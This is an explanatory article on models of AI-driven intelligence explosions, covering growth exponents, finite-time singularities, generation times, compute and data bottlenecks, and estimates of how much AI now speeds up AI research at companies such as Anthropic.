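The constant k scales the growth rate, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly that rate depends on the current level of A. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, whatever its level. If p is 1, doubling A doubles its growth rate, as with compound interest. If p is 2, doubling A quadruples its growth rate.

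The table compares three quantities that start at 1 with a growth rate of 10% a year.

| Time | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 years | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 years | 4 | 7.39 | no value |

After five years, the fastest-growing quantity is only 28% larger than the slowest-growing one, so it is hard to tell from early data which kind of growth is under way.

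The difference comes from the time each doubling takes. In each doubling, A has to grow by twice as much as in the one before, and at matching points it grows 2<sup>p</sup> times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1−p</sup> times as long as the last. With p = ½, that is about 1.41 times as long, and growth is slower than exponential. With p = 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the doubling times add up to a finite total and A reaches infinity on a definite date. This curve is a hyperbola, and the date is called a finite-time singularity. Any p above 1 produces one.

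According to *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), A becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (g(p − 1)) years, where g is its initial annual growth rate. If g is 10%, this takes 10 years for p = 2, 100 years for p = 1.1 and 1,000 years for p = 1.01. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because it requires p to be exactly 1. But growth would look exponential for a long time if p were very close to 1, whether above or below it.

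Hyperbolic growth has fitted real data before. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size over the past million years, which corresponds to p = 2. The pattern did not last, as Thorstad's example of the 1960 projection shows.

### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research that breaks p into parts:

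dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is a constant for their productivity. Researchers working at the same time partly repeat each other's work and have to coordinate, so the standard model sets the exponent λ (lambda) at 1 or less. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.6 if λ is 0.7.

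The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, a problem Thorstad compared to fishing in an unstocked pond. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers keeps A growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same amount to A every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With a fixed workforce, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, and this rules out even exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to population growth, which better technology had helped to support.

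AI systems can supply a growing workforce much more directly. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that L, the amount of AI labour, equals the compute C that runs them multiplied by their efficiency A. If a new method halves the compute each AI worker needs, the same computers can run twice as many workers. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

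so the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two feedback loops that add up to this total. One is the direct effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones, which contributes 1 − β. The other passes through the AI workforce and contributes λ in this simple model.

The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently, when the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1.

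The ratio r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of the workforce when A grows at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain r this way in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. In Jones's model the growth rate of A is δL<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. For that rate to stay constant, A<sup>β</sup> must rise in proportion to L<sup>λ</sup>, so A rises in proportion to L<sup>r</sup>. If r is 2, the workforce has to grow only half as fast as A to keep progress steady. An AI workforce grows as fast as A, so progress speeds up. If r is ½, the workforce would have to grow twice as fast as A to keep progress steady, so progress slows down.

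Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* similarly argues that if the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research that went into it, the conventional model implies an explosion once the algorithms themselves multiply the research.

In this equation, with λ = 0.7, doubling compute makes progress about 1.6 times as fast but does not change p. More chips would therefore make any singularity come sooner without affecting whether one occurs. This result depends on a simplification, since the equation counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not the compute their experiments need.

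Other models include more loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects research in several sectors and adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Its condition for explosive growth again compares the combined strength of the loops with diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

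### From 4.5 months to infinity

In their supplement, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research. These values give r = 1.39 and p = 1.39. Here r and p agree only because β happens to be close to 1, since p − 1 = β(r − 1).

With these values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about half a month. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. Nine doublings take about 17 months.

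The series does not have to stop there. All the doublings together, infinitely many of them, take

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months

In this model, the time left before A becomes infinite is always 19 months divided by the speed-up so far. When progress is ten times as fast as at the start, just under two months are left. When it is a hundred times as fast, six days are left, and A doubles in 33 hours.

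The equation must therefore stop being accurate before month 19. Chan and colleagues accept this, noting that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress reaches computational and physical limits. Their claim of a tenfold speed-up is more modest, but it still requires r to stay at 1.39 while A rises about 370-fold. The equation cannot show that r would stay there, because it assumes λ and β are constant. Economists have also tested it mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the example.

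The value of λ is also somewhat doubtful. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model assumes at most a doubling. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. But if λ were 1 and β were low enough to keep r at 1.39, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last. Progress would be ten times faster after about 23 months and would become infinite after about 26. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the sizes of λ and β also affect how soon.

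If λ is 0.70, half the value in the example, and β is still 1.01, then r and p are both 0.69, and each doubling takes about 24% longer than the last. The table compares this case with the original one, with steady growth, and with a research workforce that never grows. In all four cases, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Case | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
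|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforce, λ = 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 17 months |
| AI workforce, λ = β | 1 | 1 | 40.5 months |
| AI workforce, λ = 0.70 | 0.69 | 1.24 | 9 years 3 months |
| Fixed workforce, β = 1.01 | −0.01 | 2.01 | about 200 years |

An automated workforce can greatly speed up progress even when r is below 1 and there is no intelligence explosion. In the λ = 0.70 case, A becomes 512 times as large within a decade, while the same gain takes two centuries with the fixed workforce. Writers often say that progress "fizzles out" when r is below 1, but this is true only of the growth rate, which in this case falls to about a seventh of its starting value after nine doublings.

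### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord's paper shows that this is specific to powers of A. He replaces kA<sup>p</sup> with any function f(A) that stays positive, and asks how long A takes to reach infinity.

If A rises at speed f(A), a small step of size dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A). Adding up all the steps from the starting level A<sub>0</sub> gives the total:

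t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A<sub>0</sub> to infinity

If A grows at rate f(A), it has a finite-time singularity at t* exactly when the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity is finite. With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the integral is 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. With f(A) = A, the integral grows like the logarithm of A and has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite. The requirement that the integral be infinite is called the Osgood condition, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* uses it to prove when a model of self-improving AI cannot have a finite-time singularity.

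Ord's main example is dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate, log A, rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A), which gives the time A takes to reach infinity, is infinite, so A is finite on every date. Log A grows exponentially, so the number of zeros in A doubles at regular intervals. A quantity that starts at 10 goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and after ten intervals it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros.

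This equation could describe research in which each AI researcher benefits a little from the work of all the others. If there are A researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, the total is A log A. Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

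Ord thinks the range of functions between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. If dA/dt = A log A, A grows faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in finite time, but it does reach infinity if the equation is dA/dt = A(log A)². A small amount of duplicated effort or rising difficulty could push growth back below this range. Under the first equation, for any A above 1, a 1% rise in A always raises the speed of progress by more than 1%. Growth would therefore always meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration without producing an intelligence explosion in their strict sense. Whether A reaches infinity depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range cannot settle it. Ord still counts such measurements as limited evidence.

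### Generation time

In smooth equations, every improvement immediately helps produce the next. In reality, an AI system has to design, train and test a successor, or improve some part of the research process, before the gain can feed back. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time. The generation time matters more to his argument than the A log A example, because it makes a finite-time singularity much harder to reach.

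A system that starts at A = 1 and gains A² in each three-month generation grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 by the end of the first year. After two years it reaches about 10<sup>52</sup>, which is still finite, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. The continuous version of the same equation, dA/dt = A² with three months as the unit of time, becomes infinite after exactly three months, when the stepwise version has only doubled.

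Now suppose each generation lasts half as long as the one before, starting again at three months, and improves A by only 10%. The generations take 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, which adds up to six months. Infinitely many generations fit into that time, so A does become infinite. About four hours before the six months end, ten generations have passed and A has risen only 2.6-fold. The 20th generation would have to be designed, trained and tested in 15 seconds.

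Ord's theorem states two conditions for a singularity of this kind. The generation times must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and the gains in A must add up without limit. Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. Even if the generation times approach zero, their total can be infinite if they shrink too slowly. For example, if the generations take 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, the first thousand take less than two years, but the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

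Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the example with fixed three-month generations, A rises more than a thousandfold during the fifth generation, an average of one doubling every eight days. Fixed generations never produce a singularity, even though doubling times keep falling towards zero, which might lead an observer to expect one.

Solomonoff's speed explosion meets the Zeno condition because its AI designers work twice as fast after each doubling of processor speed. Ord thinks it very unlikely that any real loop could keep shortening like this forever. For instance, a laboratory might cut the time it takes to train each model, but he expects training time to reach a minimum.

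The same correction applies to Chan and colleagues' example. By the third doubling, A doubles in less than three months in the smooth model, but they report that a training run can currently take three months or more. If the returns stay as in their example but the gains take effect only at the end of each three-month round, A is about 18 times its starting level after 18 months, compared with about 1,900 times in the smooth model. It takes 30 months to reach roughly 1,900 times. Progress still accelerates, but there is no longer a singularity at 19 months.

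Three-month rounds may be too pessimistic, because developers can improve an existing model through further training or better tools without waiting for a new training run. Ord suggests that regulators could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

Jones's equation has a related defect. It sets no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel, so a sudden huge increase in the workforce would produce almost instant progress. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many star researchers could not deliver infinite software progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits how much additional research effort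 can achieve. They consider his model more realistic in this respect but harder to estimate from data.

### More workers or better ones

The equation L = CA models growth in the number of AI workers, not in their intelligence, so it describes what Ord calls a labour explosion. But more workers can't always substitute for better ones. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

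Chan and colleagues try to cover both kinds of progress. If A measures how efficiently a finished model uses compute, doubling A doubles the number of workers, and the equation follows directly. If A measures how efficiently training uses compute, a developer can use the gain to train a more capable model. For this case, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Intelligence may contribute far more to research than the number of researchers does, which would make r higher. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has probably grown more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence would make r lower.

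The choice of scale matters less for a finite-time singularity than for exponential growth. Exponential growth can look linear on another scale. In chess, for example, when the odds of winning grow exponentially, Elo points grow linearly. But if A goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. Ord concludes that a test for a singularity gives the same answer on many different scales.

Whether an AI system's growth reaches infinity can depend on how it is measured. Suppose A is the average number of tasks a system completes between mistakes. A success rate of 99% corresponds to 100 tasks per mistake, 99.9% to 1,000, and 100% to infinity. The system could reach infinity on this measure by becoming perfect at one kind of task. Ord argues that time horizons, which measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, have a similar weakness. A system with an infinite horizon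 would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Efficiency may have the same weakness. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord suggests that performance might level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited compute. The explosion the equation describes could then run its full course and still leave systems worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

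### How the growth would end

Modelers usually represent a ceiling on A by subtracting from its growth rate a term that is negligible at first. For example, exponential growth becomes an S-curve if the equation is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The extra term removes 1% of the growth when A is 1% of K, half when A is half of K, and all of it when A reaches K. Ord applies the same method to faster-than-exponential growth. In either case, early data would show little trace of the ceiling.

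The ceiling need not be the highest intelligence possible. The best possible silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural networks may fall far short of what the best algorithms could do with the same chips. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge. Flaws in the AI system that started the process, or growing complexity, could also stall it earlier. Two explosions could therefore end at quite different levels, and forecasts that assume every explosion ends in perfect rationality go beyond what the models support.

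Ord thinks a floor on the generation time is particularly likely, and it would take effect before any ceiling on A. Some improvement loops take far longer than others. An AI system can take only seconds to revise the software around it, but finding a better method for the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the whole, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slow loops also make progress.

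In his preferred scenario, people do the research at first and A grows exponentially at human speed. As AI systems take over, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until A levels off near its ceiling. If each generation improved A by 50% and the generation time fell from a year to a month, growth would rise from 50% a year to about 130-fold a year. A hyperbola could fit the middle phase well and then fail while A was still far below its ceiling.

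The difficulty of reaching a singularity does not reassure Ord about safety. If AI merely made every stage of research ten times as fast, the growth curve would keep its shape, but a decade of progress would take a year.

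## What could slow or stop the feedback loop

In Jones's equation, an automated workforce needs only more of itself to keep improving AI. A real laboratory also needs computers for experiments, training data, people for the tasks that machines do badly, and months to train each large model. Any of these could hold back the feedback loop once AI systems supply most of the labour, and so could the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers have tried to measure some of these constraints, but so far the case for the others rests on argument alone.

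| Friction | How it would slow the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Each improvement makes the next one harder to find | Estimates from paper counts and company data, with wide margins of error |
| Experimental compute | More researchers have to share the same computers | Two estimates from four companies, which conflict |
| Training compute | Some algorithms help much only on large budgets | Small experiments, extrapolated to large scale |
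| Data | Models run short of material to learn from | A forecast of supply, but no measurement of the effect on the loop |
| Hard-to-automate tasks | People remain the slowest part of the process | Models and argument |
| Long training runs | Each generation has to wait for the last | Known lengths of runs, but only argument about their effect |

### Diminishing returns

The standard evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed much more research labour over time to maintain the same rate of progress.

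Such findings show that β is above 0, but not that r, the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort, is below 1. In Thorstad's semiconductor figures, chip capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so r was about 5 even though research productivity had collapsed. This figure probably overstates what labour alone can do, because Bloom and his co-authors measure effort in dollars, which also pay for equipment.

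Ho and Whitfill looked for the same ratio in three fields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published each year, and results by using existing estimates of how quickly each field had reduced the training compute needed for a given performance. Those estimates give one average growth rate per field instead of a yearly series, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume a constant rate of progress. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and narrows it with the data.

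Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, are much wider. Chan and colleagues give them as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, excludes values below 1. The individual values of λ and β are even less certain, because when effort and efficiency grow steadily, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β but learn little about either value alone. Ho and Whitfill consider it unrealistic that λ comes out above 1, but hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

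Paper counts miss most of the engineering that goes into a large model, so Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting compute by its share of the research budget, roughly two-thirds, they found that total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency in language models grew about threefold a year. The growth rates of effort and efficiency imply an r of about 0.96.

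Cunningham and colleagues make a similar calculation with rounder numbers. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. But the published estimates they collect for efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows the value of r that each estimate would imply if effort still tripled. "Pretraining" is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large amount of text.

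| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole development process | 2.1 |

Some of the likely errors have a known direction. Training compute grew rapidly throughout the period, and part of the progress credited to better software may have depended on bigger computers, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than it was in the past. Other errors make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better tools for the finished model. Companies also use ideas from universities, where Ho and Whitfill think the number of researchers and the supply of compute grew more slowly. Including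 universities would show slower growth in effort for the same results, and therefore a higher r.

Nobody knows which of these errors is larger. Most of the estimates are close to 1, so a modest correction in either direction could determine whether diminishing returns alone would stop an acceleration.

### Computing power for experiments

The estimates from paper counts treat research effort as a single quantity that AI systems can multiply. In a software-only loop, AI systems multiply the labour but not the chips, so a million automated researchers have to share the computers that a few thousand people used before.

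Ho and Whitfill estimate the effect with a standard formula in which research effort is K<sup>2/3</sup>L<sup>1/3</sup>, where K is experimental compute and L is labour. The exponents are based on each input's share of spending. OpenAI budgeted $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute in 2024, so compute's share was 59%. A more careful count, which includes staff equity, raises that share to about 75%, and the exponent of two-thirds is the average of the two estimates.

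With these weights, eight times as much labour only doubles research effort, and r falls to a third of its previous value, which lowers the central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Even the highest estimate would exceed 1 only if compute's weight were below about 47%. Chan and colleagues omit this correction from their example of a tenfold speed-up.

The formula above assumes a moderate degree of substitution between compute and labour, with an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), of 1. This elasticity is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Its true value could be higher or lower. If σ is greater than 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of compute, but if σ is less than 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however large the workforce becomes.

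The ceiling on the speed of software progress may be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times faster. If compute and labour have equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about ten times faster at that σ, but slightly less than twice as fast at a σ of 0.5. A σ below 1 rules out growth to infinity, but whether it rules out an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense depends on how far below 1 it is.

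Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they measured how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response. The increase was large, which gave a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, automated researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

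Their second calculation replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests on models close in size to the newest ones. They calculate this number by dividing research compute by the compute of the company's training runs. Training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips became cheaper. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

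Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. In the first estimate, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold, though not by a statistically clear margin.

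One reply to the compute objection is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson observe that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If doubling A halves the compute needed to run an experiment as well as an AI worker, both inputs double, and r is not reduced, whatever the value of σ.

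This reply fails if useful experiments have to stay near the frontier. An improvement that lets an old experiment run on less compute also lets the developer train a better model, and improving that model requires larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that the two effects cancel out, so the developer can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. The dispute is therefore about how small an experiment can be and still show what works at full scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve the technique.

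As a direct test, Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and comparing how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Algorithms that need large budgets

Small experiments would have badly underrated the transformer, the most important recent advance in language models and the design behind most current ones. It replaced an older design, the LSTM. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small versions of both, with up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. By extrapolation, they estimate an advantage of about 77-fold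 at the compute budgets of 2017 and, for an early form of transformer, 352-fold at those of 2023.

Most of the other improvements tested helped about equally at every scale, but their combined gain was less than tenfold. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text made up 88% of the explained progress, measured logarithmically, and the gains from both depend on scale.

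Growing budgets can make a single invention look like continuous progress. Suppose a new algorithm is twice as efficient as the old one on a budget of 1, and its advantage doubles each time the budget grows tenfold. A developer with budgets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in successive years would measure advantages of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Efficiency would seem to double every year, although the algorithm had not changed. A developer whose budget stayed at 1 would measure an advantage of 2 every year.

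In a software-only explosion, training compute stays fixed for every developer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic quality, A. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Any better algorithms that automated researchers found after that would add nothing until T grew.

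The experiments are good evidence that past progress overstates what software alone could have achieved, but they don't settle the question, for two reasons. First, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated far beyond the models they trained, and a small error in the trend would change the large-scale figures considerably. They also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. Second, Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept growing. If so, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would look for other kinds of algorithm and might find them. Recent AI has had no period of flat compute in which to test this.

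### Data

Better algorithms are of limited use without suitable training data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Human experts can write demonstrations, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system that is already more capable than they are.

Developers increasingly avoid both limits by having a model generate its own attempts at a problem, checking the attempts automatically and training on the results. This works well in mathematics and coding, and it suits AI research too. But data could remain scarce in fields that depend on slow feedback from the real world. The loop might therefore continue despite a shortage, with the systems it produces improving mainly at tasks whose answers are easy to check.

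Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, with Ho and others, who concluded in a 2024 study that most of it lets models get more from the data they have. If Millidge is right, the effect on the feedback loop depends heavily on the type of data. Developers can seemingly gain only once from filtering poor text out of a pretraining collection, but AI systems could help produce many more training problems with checkable answers. Companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, and Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with different datasets, so the extent to which data would slow the loop remains open to argument.

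### Tasks and components that AI does not speed up

In Thorstad's bottleneck argument, the tasks AI cannot do limit the speed of the whole process. A feedback loop also depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do those tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better AI technology: more AI research from the same compute, and a smaller share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out compute bottlenecks to focus on whether AI labour can replace human labour.

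In the simplest case, AI systems finish their tasks almost instantly, and a fixed number of people do the rest. Research then speeds up only as fast as the human share shrinks. If r is 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' example, progress accelerates only if every doubling of A reduces the human share by at least 39%. With a smaller reduction, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than people are freed to look for them. Nobody has measured how quickly the share is shrinking.

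Something similar can happen within an AI system if automated research improves some components and not others. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with a system that runs two necessary processes, whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A<sub>1</sub> + 1/A<sub>2</sub>

Here A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> are the efficiencies of the two processes, and 1/A is the compute the whole system needs for a given result. In the table, A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> both start at 2, and AI research keeps doubling A<sub>2</sub> while A<sub>1</sub> stays the same.

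| A<sub>2</sub> | Cost of process 1 | Cost of process 2 | A | Gain in A from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.03125 | 1.88 | 6% |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | |

Overall efficiency can never more than double, because process 1 still takes as many resources as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. If A<sub>2</sub> doubled faster and faster, growth in A could accelerate at first, and an observer might take this for the start of an explosion. Growth would then stall unless AI also began to improve process 1.

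A component may also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a model on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's possible speed, even perfect code can only double the current speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when engineers make a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. This expectation is reasonable, but they present it as reasoning from first principles and ask for data on which algorithms AI is improving most.

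### Long training runs

Adding researchers doesn't make a three-month training run finish sooner. Developers can shorten the run, but only by giving up some of the capability gained from better algorithms. If algorithms become eight times as efficient, a developer can match its previous model in 11 days of training instead of 90, but getting the full gain in capability still takes 90 days. A 32-day run would capture part of the gain, equivalent to training the old model with about 2.8 times as much compute.

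Chan and colleagues think an automated laboratory might reduce delays from training by using shorter training runs or doing further work on an existing model, but they don't know how much either would help. They report no direct evidence on how much training runs and other slow processes would hold back such a laboratory.

### Loops through chips and revenue

Several of these objections assume that the stock of chips is fixed. That is reasonable over a few months, but over several years AI could help design better chips and earn the money to buy more. Davidson and colleagues include such feedback loops in their model. *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast episode about their work, lists three kinds of progress that reinforce one another: software, hardware and technology generally.

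Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain acceleration separately can sustain it together. Suppose a 1% rise in software efficiency makes software progress 0.8% faster and hardware progress 0.4% faster, while a 1% rise in hardware efficiency makes hardware progress 0.8% faster and software progress 0.4% faster. If only one of them improves, its progress speeds up by a smaller percentage than its efficiency rises, so its growth rate falls. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each becomes 1.2% faster, so both growth rates rise. Cunningham and colleagues give the general rule that acceleration sustains itself if the matrix of all such percentages has a dominant eigenvalue above 1, and in this example it is 1.2.

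In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, a singularity occurred with only 5% automation outside software. They found that sufficiently fast automation can overcome bottlenecks, contrary to the claim that any bottleneck must stop the process. They did not establish that automation will be fast enough.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements supported by qualitative reasoning, and they don't cover how soon progress would accelerate. The chip production loop has the best odds but is much slower than the software loop.

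The revenue loop already operates inside AI companies, where better models bring in money for more chips. Its strength is hard to estimate because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, outside investors finance most of the companies' spending. Budgets therefore depend on what investors expect as well as on what the models earn. The loop could also slow if the wider economy cannot supply enough power, factories and capital. For now, the supply of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, AI research would continue, but its pace would depend on how fast companies could build and pay for new computers.

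## How far AI has sped up AI research

AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that build them, so researchers can look for signs of the feedback loop. The published figures measure three different things: the share of the work that AI does, how much faster people work with it, and how fast AI improves. A laboratory could hand most of its coding to AI without finishing projects any sooner. It could also finish projects sooner without improving its models any faster, if the extra projects taught it little.

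### Share of the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports the best-known figure: in May 2026, the company could trace over 80% of the lines of code it merged into production to Claude, its AI model. Anthropic considers this a cautious count because its tracing method misses some of Claude's lines, and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

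AI can write a large share of the code while raising productivity only a little. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand and Claude adds 400, so that Claude's share is 80%. If Claude's lines are as useful as the engineer's, output has risen fivefold. If they are a quarter as useful, it has doubled, and if they are useless, it hasn't changed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a 2025 post that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very low value. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

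In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure based on tasks instead of lines of code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind it, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so people still directed Claude closely for most of it.

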